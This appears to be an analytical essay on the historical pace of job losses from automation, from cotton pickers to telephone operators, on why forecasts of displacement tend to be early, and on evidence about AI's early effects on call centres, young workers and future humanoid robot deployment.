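The level of pay seems to matter less to the pace of automation than how fast the machine gets cheaper. Replacing a low-paid worker saves little, yet cotton and tomato pickers, who earned very low wages, lost their work faster than almost anyone, while truck drivers, who earn more than the median wage, have lost none. The cost of picking cotton by machine fell by about 4 percent a year, whereas a mowing robot still barely pays for itself on a contractor's rounds. Machine costs are only part of the explanation for tomatoes. California's growers bought harvesters because their workers had gone, even though there was no measurable rise in farm wages.

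The telephone network is the main evidence that the need to reorganise slows automation. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast it with hybrid corn and antibiotics, which spread quickly because farmers and doctors could adopt them without changing much else. Barcode scanners were more like the telephone network, because a shop needed stock-control software, trained staff and suppliers who printed codes on their packaging to get the full benefit.

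Elevators took decades to automate because the equipment was not ready, even though a landlord could automate an elevator without reorganising the business of everyone in the building. Cotton and tomatoes needed new plant varieties, and cotton also needed new gins, yet both crops mechanised quickly. Breeders and engineers did much of that work once for all growers, whereas AT&T had to repeat its preparations in each city, which took two to three years each time.

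Laws have both hastened and delayed job losses. The end of the bracero programme brought the tomato harvester into general use within a few years, while looser branching laws helped banks keep tellers. California did not allow companies to test heavy driverless trucks until April 2026. Texas allowed it earlier, but companies there still had only a few dozen of the trucks. Unions have had less effect. New York's elevator operators were well organised but still lost most of their jobs.

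Laws can delay job losses from automation much longer than unions can. New Jersey banned self-service petrol in 1949, and the ban kept attendants at the pumps for more than seventy years. Histories of automation rarely include trades with that much protection, so these eleven cases probably understate how long laws can delay job losses.

On this evidence, the tasks machines can't yet do and growing demand mostly determine when jobs start to fall. After that, the pace depends mostly on the cost of each machine and the work needed to install it. Eleven trades are too few to rank five explanations with much confidence, especially since several are famous because the change was dramatic.

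### Why cotton pickers, tomato pickers and handloom weavers lost out so fast

Cotton was hard to mechanise because its bolls ripen at different times, as Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* explains. International Harvester's "Old Red", a picker of the design that finally succeeded, was built in 1943 and stayed in service until 1959, according to Invention & Technology's *Farmall Tractor*.

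In all three trades, a single task made up most of the paid work, so a machine that did that task left little else to do. Employers also had few people to dismiss, because growers hired pickers season by season and merchants paid weavers by the piece. They could just offer less work or less money. A grower could switch to machines between one harvest and the next without waiting for anyone else to do the same. Power looms also kept getting faster.

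The change came so fast that people had little time to adjust. Most of the rural workforce in the American South had left by 1970, as Heinicke and Grove describe, though many left before the mechanical cotton picker reached their county.

Jobs in these trades disappeared quickly only once the decline began. Anyone who assumed that job losses would begin with the first machine would have been badly wrong about weavers and cotton pickers, but only a few years off about tomato pickers.

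### How forecasts came to be early

Forecasters often assume that job losses will closely follow a successful demonstration. Rust's cotton picker alarmed people in Mississippi in 1936, twelve years before cotton pickers were mass-produced. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. Waymo began selling driverless rides to the public 33 years later.

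Brooks argues that people confuse processes that move at very different speeds. A new idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, while excitement about it can build within months. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to reach wide use, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping an economy takes over 50 years of large-scale deployment. Brooks drew these rules of thumb from examples he chose. They fit tractors and telephones well, but the tomato harvester took much less time.

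Another error is to treat an occupation as a single task, as in the headline estimates of 3 million threatened truckers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the similar example of accountants, some of whom mainly prepare tax returns while others do work that tax software would not affect. It also warns against assuming that an occupation contains a fixed amount of work. When a machine takes over one task, the employer may give the same workers other tasks, as golf clubs did when they bought robotic mowers.

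Many forecasts also count the jobs machines remove but leave out the jobs growth adds. Suppose a machine takes over 20 percent of a trade's work in ten years, while demand grows by 1.5 percent a year. Demand is then 16 percent higher after ten years, so employment falls by only about 7 percent (0.8 × 1.16 = 0.93). The bureau notes that writers on automation usually ignore population growth, which raises demand even if prices don't fall.

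Sellers' timetables have been among the worst guides to the pace of automation. Lyft, Tesla and Aurora all missed theirs, and a company that needs investors has good reason to promise early results. But sellers' forecasts can also be too low, as International Harvester's were for cotton pickers. It was probably more cautious because it was planning factories, and an overestimate would have left it with machines it couldn't sell.

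### Five conditions at 70 percent

A forecast of job loss usually needs several things to go right. For driverless trucks to take over half of long-haul work by a given year, they must handle the routes in most weather, cost less than a driver, win permission in enough states, come off production lines in tens of thousands, and find carriers willing to rearrange their depots. Suppose each condition is 70 percent likely, given that the earlier ones have come true:

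P = 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

Each step looks more likely than not, but the whole forecast has about a 17 percent chance of being right. If each step were 90 percent likely, that chance would be 59 percent. For the whole forecast to be an even bet, each step would need to be about 87 percent likely.

The method can also make change look too unlikely. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded, and success at one step often makes the next more likely. A truck that works and saves money gives regulators, factories and carriers reasons to cooperate, so the later probabilities may be closer to 90 percent than 70. Splitting the story into more steps also pushes the answer towards zero if the forecaster doesn't raise the probability of each step.

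There may also be more than one route to the same result. Bank tellers, for example, kept their jobs alongside the cash machine and then lost many of them to online and mobile banking. If two independent routes each have a 17 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 31 percent.

### How well forecasters have scored

People tend to expect their own projects to finish sooner than similar projects did, a habit that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in 1979. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to take 34 days on average but took 56, and only about 30 percent finished by the day they had predicted.

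The usual remedy is to start from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past projects. Kahneman once worked with a team that took eight years to write a school textbook. Its members had all estimated about two years before one of them recalled that comparable teams had taken seven to ten years, and that about 40 percent had never finished.

The planning fallacy explains a company's launch dates better than it explains an outsider's forecast. When Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict how long others would take to finish a task, the optimism disappeared. Outsiders who expect fast job losses are more likely to be making one of the other errors or trusting the company's dates.

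In a well-known study, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and reported that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced this result to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and several people, including Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeated the original finding.

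Their other main finding mostly holds up. In Armstrong's reanalysis, 36 percent of the predictions placed AI 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54 percent among researchers working on general-purpose AI and 27 percent among other AI researchers. The pattern suggests people choose dates that are comfortably far away, but it does not prove the dates wrong, since a 20-year prediction made in 2007 cannot be checked until 2027.

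Shorter predictions are easier to score. Patrick Levermore (2023) checked 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, who had expected about nine of them within five and a half years. Levermore judged that ten had happened. He also calculated a Brier score:

B = (1/N) Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Here p_i is the probability given to milestone i, o_i is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of milestones. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse with all their dates 1.5 times as distant, or closer by the same factor, so they had no strong overall lean towards early or late. But their forecasts were not very informative, since giving every milestone a 31 percent chance, the share that happened, would also have scored about 0.21, though nobody knew that share in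 advance.

Software that writes text and code improved faster than the researchers had expected, and robots improved more slowly, so the two errors partly cancelled out. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the 2016 survey implied that a machine would fold laundry as well as the best humans by mid-2021 and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals by 2066. According to Levermore, the laundry milestone was still unmet in February 2023.

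The forecast for mathematics was far too slow. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of wiring a new house within 17 years and of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize list within 27. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November 2026, three years after the survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list.

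A 2022 forecasting tournament showed a similar split between software and physical technology. Its 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached that level in time. But they expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Driverless trucks and fruit-picking machines are more like carbon capture than like software, because someone has to build and maintain each machine.

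However, use does not always lag behind ability. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from 421 people, most of whom expected very rapid progress. Their median forecasts of AI test scores were mostly close. They expected three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

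Simple forecasting rules have done surprisingly well. Individual forecasters in the tournament failed to beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend, although the median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) tested statistical models on 2,393 forecasts of technical advances between 2005 and 2023. Models that used only past advances were more accurate in most years than models that also used twenty measures of the products on sale, and the added measures made the more confident forecasts overconfident. The nearest equivalent for a trade is to start from its recent employment trend, which would have worked for cashiers from 2008 to 2018 but not for British weavers in 1831.

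The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the answers implied a wait of 17 years, compared with 34 years when they asked for the probability by certain years. The combined date was 2047, but it was 2116 when they asked about every occupation instead of every task. Before answering the occupation question, respondents had considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think of obstacles.

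Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions. Even so, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the later date as requiring economic deployment. People confused feasibility with adoption in the same way when they treated Frey and Osborne's 47 percent as a forecast of job losses.

### What can be said for the forecasters

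People remember failed alarms better than failed reassurances. In 1964 an AT&T executive wrongly expected to need as many operators as before, and in 2004 two economists wrongly doubted that anyone could program a car to turn left across traffic. Cautious forecasts about AI can also be undercounted. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes Donald Michie's early-1970s poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, most of whom did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala's database counts the poll as one prediction, so it gives 67 mostly cautious people the same weight as one enthusiast.

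Sceptics' forecasts should be checked too. In 2018 Brooks made predictions with specific dates, partly in response to fears that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear (Brooks, 2022, *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*). One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Brooks declared it safe in July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and this looks right, since Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas that September. Brooks had originally meant taxis without remote helpers but agreed to count Waymo's.

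By that looser standard, another of the predictions looks much too pessimistic. Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo has sold rides across much of San Francisco since 2023, though its cars do not always stop exactly where the passenger asks. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks also admits to missing the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Its total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, or about 38 percent a year, so complex hardware can sometimes spread fast.

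Some forecasters gave no date, and others made their forecasts conditional. The Triple Revolution committee declined to name a year, and the International Transport Forum described what would happen if driverless trucks spread quickly. Scoring such statements as plain predictions would be unfair. But a warning without a date is little use to a driver deciding whether to train for another job, and a conditional one helps only if someone also estimates how likely the condition is.

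Governments can also prevent what a warning predicts by acting on it. It is hard to show that this happened in the 1960s. The tax cut that helped bring unemployment down became law in February 1964, a month before the committee wrote to President Johnson, although worry about jobs had been building for years. Forecasts can also speed up automation. If talk of driverless trucks discourages young people from becoming drivers, carriers have to raise wages, and a driverless truck becomes a better investment.

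## Whether past rates still hold for machines built on AI

Most past machines, such as the mechanical cotton picker and the dial telephone exchange, replaced work in one trade or a few, so displaced workers could look for jobs in others. A single AI system can already draft letters, answer customers and write software, and related methods steer trucks and taxis. If one technology can do so many kinds of work, job losses could come faster than they did when machines replaced work in one trade at a time.

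### Why the pace could rise

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI suddenly masters narrow groups of tasks, like a crashing wave, or improves steadily at nearly everything, like a rising tide. Experienced workers made about 60,000 evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the O\*NET database, and the results looked much more like a rising tide. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, AI models succeeded about 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the best models will complete most text-based tasks with 88 to 97 percent success by 2030, though only to a minimally acceptable standard.

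Workers get more warning when AI improves gradually at many tasks than when it improves abruptly at a few, but they have fewer other jobs to move to. Schmidt and colleagues found that occupations lost fewer jobs when new technology affected only a few of their tasks, because workers could spend more time on the rest. A system that improves at every task removes that protection. It could also shrink the occupations that displaced workers would otherwise enter. When telephone exchanges stopped hiring, for example, young women went into secretarial work instead.

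Software also spreads faster than machinery. In 1924, a farmer who wanted a tractor that could work between rows had to buy a new one, but Aurora prepared its existing trucks for rain and fog with a software release. If one robot learns to prune a hedge, its maker can copy the skill to every robot with the same hardware.

The price of AI is falling far faster than the cost of picking cotton by machine did. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of machine cotton picking fell by about 4 percent a year. At that rate, a 13-fold drop would take about 63 years. Estimates for AI vary with the test and the level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites figures from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

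AI may also speed up the research that leads to better AI and better robots. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The interviewees expected AI to go from assisting programmers to developing AI by itself, but they disagreed about what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the companies. The company researchers know the newest systems better but also have more incentive to believe in them.

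The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated how likely AI was to make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in forecasting AI gave a median of 20 percent, and superforecasters gave 8 percent.

### Why physical work could keep its old pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Better AI methods can appear within months, but companies have to turn them into reliable products, and employers have to reorganise work around those products. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until their owners redesigned the whole production floor. Deming and colleagues think AI could matter as much as steam or electricity, but they note that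 those technologies took decades to transform the labour market and conclude that it is probably too early to see AI's full effects.

Cheaper computing lowers only part of the cost of a robot. Suppose a gardening robot costs $15,000 a year, with $12,000 going to the machine and its upkeep and $3,000 to the AI that runs it. If the cost of the AI falls 13-fold in the first year, the total falls by 18 percent, to about $12,230. Another 13-fold drop lowers the total by less than 2 percent more, because almost all of the remaining cost is hardware. After that, the robot gets cheaper only as fast as motors, batteries and repairs do, unless better AI lets a simpler machine do the same work.

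Low wages could also become a bigger obstacle to automation. In the 20th century, machines mostly replaced manual tasks and raised the relative demand for educated, well-paid workers. A model by Schmidt and colleagues predicts that AI will instead raise the relative demand for occupations with less schooling, lower pay and more men, because the model assumes that AI mainly takes over mental tasks that need little experience. If people who can't find office work then compete for jobs in warehouses and gardens, pay there will rise more slowly and robots will save employers less money. The prediction holds only while AI stays mostly out of manual work, so a cheap, capable robot would undermine it.

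Gardens, kerbs and loading docks also differ from site to site, and driverless vehicles still need permission from each government in turn. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that physical research and development will probably have advanced less than digital work by the end of the decade. But it also expects strong incentives to overcome the physical bottlenecks, and more money available to do so.

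Much of this disagreement concerns different stages of automation. AI could greatly shorten the wait for a machine that can do the job, which lasted almost sixty years for elevator operators. It does less to shorten the years employers then spend buying, installing and maintaining machines. Adoption lags were already shrinking before recent AI, but mostly for technologies that needed little new equipment. Where the equipment is already in place, better software could cut jobs very quickly.

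### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for fast displacement because much of the work is routine and poorly paid, and it requires no physical labour. According to *Where will call center workers go*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a human-handled call costs $2 to $10, while an AI agent will handle one for pennies. The essay also argues that the number of calls is roughly fixed. If that is right, cheaper calls will not create enough extra demand to save the jobs.

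Global call-centre employment has started to fall, but slowly. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* put it 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023. That is a decline of about 2 percent a year, similar to the recent decline in American cashiers. Employment never fell year on year between 2009 and 2024, but it has now done so for eight quarters in a row, most steeply in the latest.

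Call-centre employment began to fall in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread, but the timing doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. Revelio's comparison of call-centre work with other office work in middle-income countries is better evidence. Employment in the two moved together until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Afterwards, call-centre employment stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing, so a general slump cannot explain the difference.

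In the Philippines, one of the largest suppliers of call-centre work, contact-centre and business-process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and employed 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The wider outsourcing industry, which employs 1.9 million, has lowered its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million. The old target required growth of 9.6 percent a year, while the new one requires about 4 percent, close to the 3.7 percent growth in 2025. The cut therefore looks partly like a correction of an ambitious plan.

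Both reports can be right, because work can move to the Philippines while it shrinks elsewhere. AI may help it move. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that labour is easier to trade between countries when software removes language barriers. Earlier research found that automatic translation of eBay listings raised exports by 17.5 percent. A company that uses AI to help move its calls from Ohio to Manila cuts American jobs, but people in Manila still answer the calls.

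AI that assists staff can also reduce hiring without replacing anyone outright. The Straits Times cites a 2025 study in which customer-support workers resolved 15 percent more issues an hour with an AI assistant, and the least experienced workers gained most. A centre handling the same number of issues would then need 13 percent fewer staff (1 − 1/1.15).

The number of US customer service representatives fell 3.7 percent, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine. The magazine puts yearly staff turnover in call centres at 30 to 45 percent. Even at 30 percent, an employer that stopped replacing leavers would lose about half its staff in two years, so jobs could disappear very fast with few layoffs, mostly hurting people who would have applied for them.

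Many callers prefer to talk to a person, and some companies that dismissed their call-centre staff soon had to rehire them. These obstacles have slowed the change so far, but they are unlikely to protect the jobs for as long as unautomated tasks protected elevator operators, because a company can switch its calls to a better model without installing anything in the caller's home.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

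Across the US economy, the clearest sign of displacement is in hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records of millions of workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll software provider, to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, by age group, up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. If the gap began to open at the end of 2022, their relative employment has fallen by about 6 percent a year. The paper's November 2025 version found a gap of 16 percent after adjusting for changes at individual firms.

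Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of economy-wide displacement. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, much as telephone companies did when they switched to dial. The gap is largest where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results early indicators rather than proof of cause. The gap narrows when they adjust for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in ADP's records. But the pattern remains when they leave out technology firms, and interest rates and remote work do not explain it.

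Other studies use difference-in-differences, the kind of before-and-after comparison that Clemens and colleagues made between states when the bracero programme ended. It is reliable only if the groups would have changed by the same amount without the event being studied. Fairlie and Wu applied this method to US survey data up to August 2026 in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026). They found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates compared with either older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

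A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), compared graduates by major. Those in the majors most exposed to AI had initial employment rates 5 percentage points lower and earned 13 percent less, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. A programmer who takes a restaurant job does not count as unemployed, which may be one reason Fairlie and Wu found so little effect.

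Low-paid workers may be losing wages rather than jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo, tracked 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by how people use Anthropic's Claude. They found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth in heavily exposed occupations declined by 6.7 percent after 2023. Among service workers the decline was 24.3 percent. That figure conflicts with Schmidt and colleagues' prediction that AI will favour low-paid work, but it probably rests on few occupations, since most service jobs involve little that a chatbot can do.

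These studies provide little evidence about janitors, pickers or drivers, because the jobs exposed to AI are mostly in offices. But they show that AI can change hiring within about three years of a product's release, much sooner than the dial telephone or the push-button elevator did.

### What forecasters expect now

In May 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. For that to happen, those jobs would have to decline by 13 percent a year, the estimated rate at which California lost tomato-picking jobs. The gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI is growing at less than half that rate.

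Surveys of AI researchers put full automation of labour much further away, but the date changes too much between surveys to plan a career around. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey with one from the year before. The median date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, while the date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. In 2016, researchers had expected full automation in about 120 years, or the 2130s, so the date moved later by 2022 and then earlier in 2023.

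Respondents to the 2016 survey also gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at driving a truck by 2027. Trucks with no one in the cab now run on some Texas roads, so the forecast was reasonable for driving on good highways, though not for a truck driver's whole job. Employers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Jobs outlook* expect the number of delivery drivers and car and van drivers to keep growing from 2025 to 2030.

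The forecasting platform Metaculus has the most detailed current forecasts for American jobs. *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reported that, at the hub's launch, Metaculus forecasters expected total US employment to fall by about 3 percent by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected growth of about 3 percent. The forecasters expected the most exposed occupations to shrink by 17.2 percent and the least exposed to grow by 4.6 percent.

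A loss of 17.2 percent in ten years would not be unusual for a single occupation, since roughly one in five shrank faster than that between 1999 and 2018. The forecast for total employment departs more from the past. Exposed occupations have often shrunk, but new jobs elsewhere nearly always made up for the losses over a decade. The forecasts come from few people, with a median of 27 forecasters per question on the hub's statistics page in early December 2026.

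Forecasters disagree most about manual work. On Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* page, one professional forecaster expects humanoid robots to affect these jobs soon because robot makers are targeting them. Another thinks the robots are too slow, expensive and clumsy now but have almost unlimited potential. A third, Yann Riviere, points out that replacing 7 million workers would take "a lot of robots".

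### How many robots, and how soon

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024, and had 5 million in use, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. The number in use grew by 9 percent, or about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, which implies steady growth of about 7 percent a year after 2026 rather than a sudden jump.

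Humanoid robots are far fewer, but their numbers are growing quickly. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, up 432 percent, according to *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). Other counts vary. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's figure of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a still higher Chinese count. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026).

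If shipments grow by a constant fraction g each year and no robot wears out, the number of years needed to build N robots is:

n = ln(1 + gN/S) / ln(1 + g)

S is the number of humanoids shipped in 2026, which counts as the first year. Judging by IDC's half-year figure, that is about 50,000 worldwide. For the United States, S is 5,000, assuming a tenth of the world's humanoids go there. The US target is 70,000 robots, which is one percent of Riviere's 7 million American labourers and movers, if each robot replaces one person. The worldwide target is 10 million robots, assuming a round one billion manual workers.

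| Yearly growth in shipments | Years to 1 percent of US labourers and movers | Years to 1 percent of the world's manual workers |
|---|---|---|
| 432 percent (humanoids, early 2026) | 2 | 4 |
| 100 percent | 4 | 8 |
| 50 percent | 5 | 11 |
| 9 percent (industrial robots, 2026 forecast) | 9 | 34 |

The growth rate in the top row is not realistic for long, because makers would have to ship 7.5 million humanoids in 2029, more than twelve times the number of industrial robots installed in 2025. Doubling every year is more plausible for a few years, but makers would still have to ship 6.4 million humanoids in 2033. China also dominates production, and American buyers face the new restrictions on foreign-made robots.

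Assuming that each robot does one worker's job is generous today. Industrial use is growing, as Yu (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, but many humanoids probably still go to laboratories, schools and shows. If only one in ten does a full worker's job, reaching one percent takes about three years longer with yearly doubling. Better software could shorten that delay by enabling robots already sold to do useful work.

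If the number of humanoid robots in the world doubled every year, it would grow from one percent of the number of manual workers to ten percent in a little over three years. By then, factories would be making about 51 million humanoids a year, more than half the number of motor vehicles the world now makes.
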